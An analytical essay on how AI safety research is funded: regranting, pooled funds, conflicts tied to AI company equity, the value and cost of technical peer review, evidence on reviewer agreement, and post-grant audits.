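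Regranting means giving individuals budgets to make grants on their own judgement. Manifund chooses the regrantors, who publish their grants and usually their reasons. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 people have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. In the cycle that ran from spring 2025 to mid-2026, they spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget on 146 grants, an average of about $14,000.

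Regrantors can act on knowledge that a foundation's staff don't have. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney, and no other regrantor contributed. Neel Nanda gave $60,000 towards a blogging fellowship that he thought the existing system had missed. Four regrantors gave Lightcone Infrastructure $135,000, and two of them mentioned that it has trouble getting money from the usual funders. Good Ventures had ruled out funding Lightcone in 2024, so these grants did what supporters of more funders hope for, on a very small scale.

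Regrantors often back the same projects. Of the 20 projects that received the most in that cycle, 12 got money from more than one regrantor, and those 12 received about $1.1 million in total. The largest amount, $365,000 for the research group Forethought, came from five people. Several experts may have separately noticed the same good work, but the comments are public, and regrantors sometimes follow one another. When Evan Hubinger funded the research group Timaeus, two others added money because of his endorsement. Becker wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of Lyptus.

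The small sums limit the damage that one optimistic regrantor can do, but also the benefit. Spending over the whole cycle was about half a per cent of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025.

### Longview and the Alignment Project

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on grants, and donors must give at least $1 million a year to use this service. It also runs its own funds. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, most of which Longview's staff had found themselves. Longview adds a separate opinion about what to fund, but the donors who rely on its advice share that opinion.

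The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also pools money from several sources, including governments, companies and philanthropists, and uses a single process to decide what to fund. Its first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full applications and funded 60 projects from the £27 million available for alignment research.

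Only about one applicant in 13 succeeded, but the competition reached 466 institutions, many of which must have been outside the philanthropic funders' networks. For an academic without contacts in AI safety, a government competition like this may be the most useful new source of funding. Some of the money came from funders already in the field, since the Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences contributed to the pool.

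OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers. AISI's role as organiser puts some distance between the companies and the choice of grants. A company could still decline to contribute to the next round if it disliked the results of this one.

### Money tied to AI companies

Far larger sums may come from people and institutions whose wealth depends on the AI companies. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience, which includes the safety of AI models. By late September 2026 the foundation had announced seven commitments totalling $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press reports cited in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The foundation does not accept applications for AI safety work.

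A foundation that owns part of a company has a conflict of interest when it funds work that could lower the company's value. Suppose its stake is worth $100 billion, and a $1 million grant pays for an investigation that lowers the company's value by 0.01%. The grant costs the foundation $1 million in cash and $10 million in assets. Its staff might make the grant anyway, and might believe that the company is better off knowing what the investigation finds. But applicants can make the same calculation, and some will avoid proposing such an investigation. Research that makes the company's products safer and easier to sell doesn't create this conflict.

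So the foundation could fund technical safety research and protection against biological attacks well, but give weak support to independent investigations, regulation or anything that would slow OpenAI down. Its list of grants, once published, will be the first real evidence. The worry will look smaller if the list includes groups that have publicly criticised the company.

*AI #195*, a newsletter by Zvi, reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 and that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company, pledged to donate his equity. Nobody seems to have published how much Anthropic's individual shareholders have given to AI safety since the listing. Employees often have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell, so the first large gifts might not come until well into 2027.

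A donor who has sold only some of their shares in a company still loses money when a grantee criticises it. Selling all of them removes that loss, though old loyalties may remain. Coefficient Giving has tried to avoid this problem in its own giving. Since October 2026, the default for it and Good Ventures has been to keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in and to give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The policy does not cover what Moskovitz owns himself.

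These shareholders are numerous and know the technology well. If they decided separately, they could reduce the concentration of judgement more than any fund in this section. Zvi expects that by default they won't, because they are busy and their expertise lies elsewhere. He predicts that they will put their money into safe, easily recognised choices or into cautious regranting organisations that all make the same mistakes. In the model, donors who all follow the same adviser count as one larger funder.

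There is a further risk if funders' wealth depends on the same companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on his draft reported that the AI model Claude had put the chance at 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI.

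If a group has three donors, each with a 10% chance of being unable to pay, and their finances are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is one in a thousand. If all three depend on the value of AI companies, the chance is close to one in ten, about the same as with one donor. One commenter suggested to Chen that this may not matter much, because safety money would be worth less if AI had stalled. That may be right if AI companies lost value because technical progress slowed. But if the cause was a government seizing control of a company, or customers leaving after an accident, safety research might be needed more than ever.

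### What more funders would cost

Each new funder means another application to write. If all 100 applicants in the model spent five hours on each of three applications, they would use 1,500 hours, against 500 with one funder. Three funders would support nearly four more strong projects than one, so each additional project would take about 260 extra hours of applicants' time. That is worthwhile if a strong project is worth more than six or seven weeks of one person's work.

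Applying to one funder at a time would save little work. The first two funders would reject most applicants, so the group would still write about 264 applications, and at three months per decision some would wait nine months for a final answer. Shorter forms help much more. Applying for a BlueDot Impact grant of up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes, and the average decision takes five days.

Funders can also wait for one another. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and two funders each think it would do $300,000 worth of good. Each would pay if necessary but would rather the other did. If both believe there is a 70% chance that the other will pay, each expects its own payment to add only 30% of $300,000, or $90,000, which is less than the cost. Both wait, and the project goes unfunded.

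Grantees who want no more than half their money from one source can make this worse, since the large funder's half may sit idle until someone else commits. Sharing the cost among funders, as the S-process does, removes the reason to wait. A matching pledge can do the same. Since 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund has made some of its grants as promises to match other donors' gifts, at rates such as two to one, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. In urgent cases, Lightcone Commons lets a trusted person pay a project at once. If the next round backs the project, the first money allocated to it refills that person's budget.

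The last drawback is that each funder looks for something different in a proposal. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Astralis wants to build AI safety work in Asia and Europe. Macroscopic cares about the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The university group with its deception probes could describe the same experiment as part of an off-switch, as the work of a European research centre or as a way to learn what AI systems experience. More funders would therefore weaken the pressure to write in one style, but they would reward applicants who are good at relabelling their work.

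A shared application reduces this, because an applicant who sends one text to everyone can't tell each funder a different story. In the 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund sent every eligible application to all three of its main tracks, so recommenders with different values read the same proposal. But funders who share applications usually share opinions too, and if evaluators read a respected colleague's notes before forming a view, their judgements become less independent. A platform could avoid most of the problem by having each evaluator record a first score before opening anyone else's notes. Applicants would still save time, and funders could average independently formed opinions.

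## What would technical reviewers change?

Combining opinions helps only if the people giving them can tell good research from bad. Coefficient Giving's technical staff and one of their critics agree that expertise makes a large difference to grants, but they mean different kinds of expertise.

In a comment on *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, a fellow grantmaker wrote that Mendel could judge interpretability and theory proposals faster than other people on the team, and that without him the team would have made fewer and less impactful grants in those areas. Mendel helped write the sections on those areas in the 2025 call, which brought in better proposals, and he started projects that the colleague would not have thought of or had time for.

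Only part of this is ordinary reviewing. An outside expert who scored proposals by email would add judgment and perhaps some speed, but would not have drafted the call for proposals or persuaded an applicant to plan something bigger. If the colleague is right, occasional reviewers give a funder only a fraction of what a specialist on staff would. The colleague was also urging people to join the team, which is a reason for caution, though recruiters rarely advertise a job by listing what they can't do themselves.

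The opposing view comes from the critic who had three calls with Coefficient Giving staff, almost certainly the LessWrong user ete, who wrote *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*. The critic thought Coefficient Giving could fund the work that people with a strong technical grasp of the hard parts of alignment consider helpful, but mostly doesn't, because most of its grantmakers lack that grasp. By the hard parts, the critic meant the problems that remain when an AI system is strong enough to take over, so nobody can safely test whether its design works. The critic allowed that some of the staff, including Mendel, understood a fair amount of the problem. The critic guessed that one more grantmaker who fully understood it and would hold to a view when colleagues disagreed might roughly double the amount of really well-directed money.

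The disagreement is about which experts to trust. Mendel's colleague argues that someone who knows interpretability will find better interpretability projects. The critic doubts that much of the interpretability and testing work the organisation pays for could ever apply to a superintelligent system. A panel of leading interpretability researchers would therefore satisfy the colleague without addressing the critic's complaint. Results will not settle the disagreement soon. In the *Opinionated Review*, the critic points out that the true test, whether advanced AI turns out well, comes too late for grantmakers to learn from it. Until then, a funder's choice of reviewers partly determines its research agenda.

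### What an expert can check

Whatever their agenda, reviewers who know the literature can usually tell from the proposal and the applicant's publications whether the idea is new, the method is sound and the applicant has the experience to carry it out.

An expert reviewing the university group's proposal to train probes to recognise deception can find out whether someone has already published the same probe. They can also ask whether the training examples contain real deception or only models following an instruction to lie, and whether two doctoral students could finish the work in two years. But they have no special knowledge of whether an AI company would install a working probe.

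How much this limits the value of technical review depends on where the uncertainty lies. Suppose a grantmaker estimates a 10–60% chance that the probe works on new models, and a 5–50% chance that a company would install a working probe. The chance of both is then 0.5–30%. If a technical reviewer narrows the first estimate to 35–45%, the chance of both is still about 2–23%. The grantmaker also needs someone who knows how AI companies choose their monitoring tools, who could narrow the second estimate to 20–40% and so bring the chance of both to 7–18%.

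Technical reviewers can also assess some claims of indirect impact. If the group says that its paper will persuade regulators to require internal monitoring, that claim depends on the probe working. A regulator who relied on a flawed paper could require a safeguard that does nothing, so a reviewer who finds the flaw also refutes the policy claim. The flaw would not refute the claim about training two future safety researchers.

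If technical reviewers keep cutting down weak claims about direct impact, applicants may instead rest their case on training and field-building, which the same reviewers can't test. A funder can't just refuse to count such benefits, since the case for Coefficient Giving's first grant to MATS rested on them. But it could ask technical reviewers to score the research before they see the impact rationale, and send the policy claims to someone who has worked for a regulator. That person could say whether the regulator has the power to make the rule, though they couldn't predict new laws.

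### How far do experts agree?

Researchers have studied expert review mostly at large public funders, where thousands of scientists score proposals. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reproduced the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They asked 43 reviewers to score and criticise proposals from the same set of 25. The reviewers did not agree at all about a proposal's quality, in either their scores or their written comments. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed a proposal than on the research in it.

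Discussion made the reviewers look more consistent than they were. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers usually call scores reliable at 0.8 or above.

| Who is compared | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Individual reviewers before discussion | 0.08 |
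| Members of the same panel after discussion | 0.67 |
| Different panels after discussion | −0.05 |

The members of each panel came to agree through discussion, but different panels reached different conclusions. A funder that saw only one panel would have mistaken its consensus for evidence that its view was correct.

These results exaggerate the problem in one respect. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, NIH had eventually funded every proposal in the experiment, some only after revision. The reviewers were therefore trying to separate excellent proposals from good ones, which is much harder than separating good ones from hopeless ones. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes a similar effect in earlier work. Seven studies had found agreement between 0 and 0.5 on a similar scale, the intraclass correlation, but several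 of them had used only a narrow band of applications, such as the top 18%. When researchers used the full range, agreement rose to 0.6 or more.

The range of applications doesn't explain everything, though. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites figures of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the United States National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 for six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund. By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement in a European Union scheme where experts, almost always three, score each proposal and then meet to discuss it. Their scores were already close before the meeting, and the paper suggests that the strength of the applications may be part of the reason.

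AI safety applications probably vary more than NIH's. The Long-Term Future Fund received both serious research plans and projects with no plausible link to its purpose, so two experts reviewing them would probably have agreed more often than Pier's reviewers did. But much of that agreement would have been about applications the fund's managers could reject without help.

Reviewers with more expertise do not seem to agree more. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* compares pairs of reviewers who knew a proposal's subject well with pairs who knew it less well. Both kinds of pair agreed on whether to fund weaker applications in 81% to 82% of cases, but on whether to fund top-scoring applications in only 33% to 35%. The more expert pairs' scores were, if anything, slightly further apart. That could mean expertise adds little, but experts may also disagree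 because each notices something real that the other missed.

The newest and largest study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether disagreement was related to reviewers' expertise, experience and similarity to each other, how thoroughly they had to review, and features of the applications. Several of these were related to how much reviewers disagreed, but most of the effects were small. For example, reviewers of the same gender disagreed less. If the same holds in AI safety, no simple rule for choosing reviewers will remove most of the disagreement.

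### Do better scores mean better research?

Agreement among reviewers matters less if their scores still predict which research succeeds. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied about 130,000 NIH grants and found that scores did predict success across NIH as a whole. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants that scored one standard deviation worse than the average funded grant tended to have fewer citations (by 15%), fewer follow-up patents (by 14%) and fewer high-impact publications (by 19%).

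A reanalysis, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, was much less encouraging. The scores picked out the top 2% of proposals, but carried almost no information about those between 2% and 20%. Given one more productive and one less productive grant from the top-scoring fifth, the scores would rank them correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Funding decisions fall in the 2% to 20% range, because NIH and similar agencies usually draw their line somewhere between the top 10% and the top 20%.

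How serious this is for an AI safety funder depends on what share of its applicants it funds. The Alignment Project funded about 7%, so its cut-off falls in the range where NIH's scores were least informative. The Long-Term Future Fund backed 30% in its busiest year, and its mistakes usually meant funding something a little below its bar. If the NIH pattern carries over, a funder with plenty of money should use experts mainly to reject unsound work, then fund nearly everything else. A funder with little money could also reject unsound work first, then choose among the remaining applications at random, which is roughly what the "modified lottery" in Biocompare's headline means.

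Citations and patents are poor measures of what AI safety funders want. A widely cited paper may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, while a little-noticed experiment may prevent one by showing that a popular safeguard is useless. Li and Agha's result therefore shows that expert review can find productive science, which is only part of what a safety funder wants.

Experts may also be biased against certain proposals. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues found in 2016 that expert evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals and to proposals close to their own field. The critic's main complaint is that Coefficient Giving misses strange but valuable projects, and a panel of experts could miss them too. And if experts are hardest on the work they know best, a proposal on probes reviewed by people who work on probes would be at a disadvantage compared with one on a subject the panel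 knows less well.

### What it would cost

In the Long-Term Future Fund's busiest year, two 3-hour reviews of each of its 878 applications would have taken about 5,300 hours, or three people working full-time for a year. The fund's managers had perhaps 1,800 hours for all their fund work.

Two reviews don't buy much certainty if reviewers agree as little as the studies suggest. Statisticians estimate the reliability of an average score with the Spearman–Brown formula

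reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of reviewers and r is the reliability of one reviewer's score. The figures for the National Science Foundation are for averages of several reviewers, so 0.2 is a reasonable guess for one reviewer of a difficult pile. The table also shows 0.4, which would suit a pile with more obvious differences.

| Reviewers per application | Reliability if r = 0.2 | Reliability if r = 0.4 | Hours for 878 applications | Full-time staff |
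|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2,600 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 5,300 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 7,900 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 15,800 | 8.8 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 42,100 | 23.4 |

To reach 0.8 with the weaker reviewers, the fund would have needed 16 reviews of every application and 23 full-time staff, which would be absurd for giving away $9.1 million. Managers could have halved the reviewing work by first rejecting applications without a plausible story and sending only the rest to experts. Two reviews of each of the remaining 439 applications would have taken about 2,600 hours.

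Technical review makes most sense for large grants, and for small ones where an expert can spot the fatal flaw in 20 minutes. At $100 an hour, the two reviews cost $600 per application. If reversing a decision gains a tenth of the grant's value, the reviews pay for themselves on $35,000 grants by changing about one decision in six. For the technical team's average grant in 2025, just under $800,000, they would need to change fewer than one in a hundred. But the fee doesn't account for the research that reviewers would otherwise do. The few people who can judge a theoretical proposal are mostly doing theoretical research, and if an hour of their time is worth $1,000, the two reviews cost more than they could gain on a $35,000 grant.

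AI models could take over some of the routine checking, such as searching for earlier work that the applicant has missed. A funder could test this with little extra work by running a model on old applications whose flaws its experts have already found, then counting how many of those flaws the model catches and how often it wrongly flags a sound proposal. But applicants can run the same model on their drafts, so it would remove careless mistakes from applications more reliably than it would expose weak ideas.

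### Staff, advisers and panels

A specialist on the staff can improve a proposal as well as judge it, but each one covers only a few subjects. MATS lists two programme officers on Coefficient Giving's technical team. Mendel had worked at Apollo and on theory, and Max Nadeau had done research on robustness and interpretability. The 2025 call covered 21 areas, so the team must depend on outsiders for many of them. MATS fellows who draft part of a future call spend much of their time reading the literature and collecting outside opinions.

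Specialists' grants are also harder for managers to challenge. Mendel's colleague counted it as an advantage that Mendel could defend interpretability grants to others. But a confident specialist will win most discussions with a manager who knows less about the subject, even when the specialist is wrong. A typical grant now needs only one active sign-off besides the investigator's, so it would help if a second specialist, inside or outside the organisation, occasionally argued against a grant.

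Informal advisers cost almost nothing, and a single adviser showed Zhang that an academic's supposedly new idea was common. But informal advisers do not have to write down or defend their opinions, and they may have seen only the grantmaker's summary of the project.

Panels suit competitions with a fixed deadline. If three experts each spent three hours on each of the Alignment Project's 101 full applications, the work would take about 900 hours, or half of one person's working year, which almost any large funder could manage. A panel can also show a funder where its experts disagree. A person who works on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's system explained in the discussion under the *Opinionated Review* that a chart shows the recommenders where they disagree most, so that they know what to discuss when they meet. Given the NIH results, the recommenders should record their scores before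 that meeting and keep them afterwards.

A panel can only choose among the proposals that a call attracts, though. The critic thought that the Alignment Project's research priorities mostly avoided the hard part of alignment, and that Schmidt Sciences seemed to limit itself to academics with good credentials, few of whom had thought deeply about the strategic problem. But the critic had seen few of the Alignment Project's grants, had barely looked into Schmidt Sciences, and thought the Alignment Project had a decent chance of being one of the best funders. If the critic is right, better reviewers would not fix the problem, because the funder excludes the missing work when it writes the call.

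### Judging the plan apart from the person

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, already separates the strategist from the project leader, as *What's wrong with grantmaking?* recommends. Its Launch Sequence is an open call for projects that would prepare the world for advanced AI, and people may submit an idea even if they don't expect to work on it. The institute develops the selected ideas into plans and publishes them, then introduces the authors to funders and helps find someone to lead each project. It pays $10,000 for a published proposal and $1,000 for a published idea.

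This arrangement would let technical reviewers assess a plan without knowing who wrote it, so neither the writer's reputation nor a friendship with the reviewer would affect the assessment. Reviewers would also need to assess each plan only once. If four teams wanted to run the same published experiment, the funder could spend ten hours on the plan and then compare the teams, instead of spending a few hours on each of four versions.

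It would also improve the impact rationale, because an author who will not receive the grant has much less to gain by exaggerating. The $10,000 still gives the author a reason to make an idea sound important, but it is small compared with two years of salary, and the author has no future renewal to protect.

The separation works better for some projects than others. A published plan can describe a scorecard of AI companies or a set of tests for monitoring software quite fully. Open-ended research is harder to specify, because the researcher changes direction after the first results, and the funder is mostly paying for the judgement behind those changes. A plan also needs someone to lead it, and good leaders are scarce. Based on conversations with grantmakers at major funders, *What's wrong with grantmaking?* suggests that they had no explicit, written strategy against which to judge proposals.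 Reviewers who don't know what a plan is supposed to contribute to will each supply their own answer, which is likely to produce the kind of disagreement that Pier and colleagues measured.

### Conflicts of interest in a small field

The people who know a subject best usually know the applicants too. Mendel's team funds his former employer, Apollo. Having worked there gives him a better view of its work than an outsider has, but also a former employee's loyalties or grudges. MATS, which has received money from Coefficient Giving, places fellows on the same technical team. Those fellows should have no part in grants to MATS.

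Outside reviewers have the same ties and some extra ones, because they apply for grants themselves. Suppose 20 people can properly judge proposals in some branch of alignment theory. If an applicant has worked with six of them, is a close friend of two others and competes with another four for grants, only eight have none of these ties. A friend may be too generous, and a competitor may be too harsh or copy the idea. When the critic suggested new regrantors to Manifund, one criterion was that they not be purely focused on their own research agendas.

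Funders have tried different rules for handling conflicts of interest. At the Long-Term Future Fund, Zhang decided for himself when to withdraw. He wrote in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* that one argument for staying involved is that the other managers would otherwise have to spend time learning what the best-informed ones already know. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, recommenders declare their conflicts at the start, and the other recommenders can vote on whether each one should step aside. The vote is better because people are poor judges of their own bias, but the voters may have the same friends as the person with the conflict.

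A funder could keep more of the expertise of people with conflicts of interest by letting them advise but not decide. They would answer written questions of fact, such as whether the method is new or the budget covers enough computing, and state their connection at the top. Someone without ties to the applicant would make the decision. Reviewers from neighbouring fields could provide some of that independence. For example, a statistician who doesn't know the applicant can judge whether the planned experiment has enough data, even without a view on whether it would help with superintelligence.

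### Checking the claims afterwards

Before a grant is made, reviewers can't test predictions about what other people will do. An independent auditor could at least find out which predictions came true by checking a sample of finished grants against the original applications. Audits would also take little time. If the Long-Term Future Fund had audited a tenth of the 263 grants from its busiest year, at 10 hours each, the audits would have taken about 260 hours, a twentieth of the time needed for two reviews of every application.

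Audits would do more to deter exaggeration when claims are easy to check. Suppose that exaggerating a claim raises an applicant's chance of a $300,000 grant by five percentage points, an expected gain of $15,000. The funder audits one grant in ten, and an applicant caught exaggerating loses future grants worth $400,000. If the claim is about a probe's accuracy, the auditor might detect the exaggeration half the time, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × $400,000, or $20,000, which exceeds the gain. If the claim is about influence on regulators, the auditor might detect the exaggeration one time in twenty, so the expected loss falls to $2,000. The funder would then have to audit more than three quarters of its grants to make exaggeration unprofitable.

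Funders could narrow this gap by asking applicants to state indirect claims in a form that someone can check later. For example, the group could name a regulator or standards body and give a 15% chance that it will cite the work within three years, rather than writing that the probe will inform regulation. A citation would not prove that the research changed a rule, but after 50 grants the funder could check whether events that applicants gave a 15% chance happened about 15% of the time. Applicants would be tempted to inflate their forecasts to impress the funder, so the funder should withhold them from the people who decide on the first grant and use them when the applicant applies for another.
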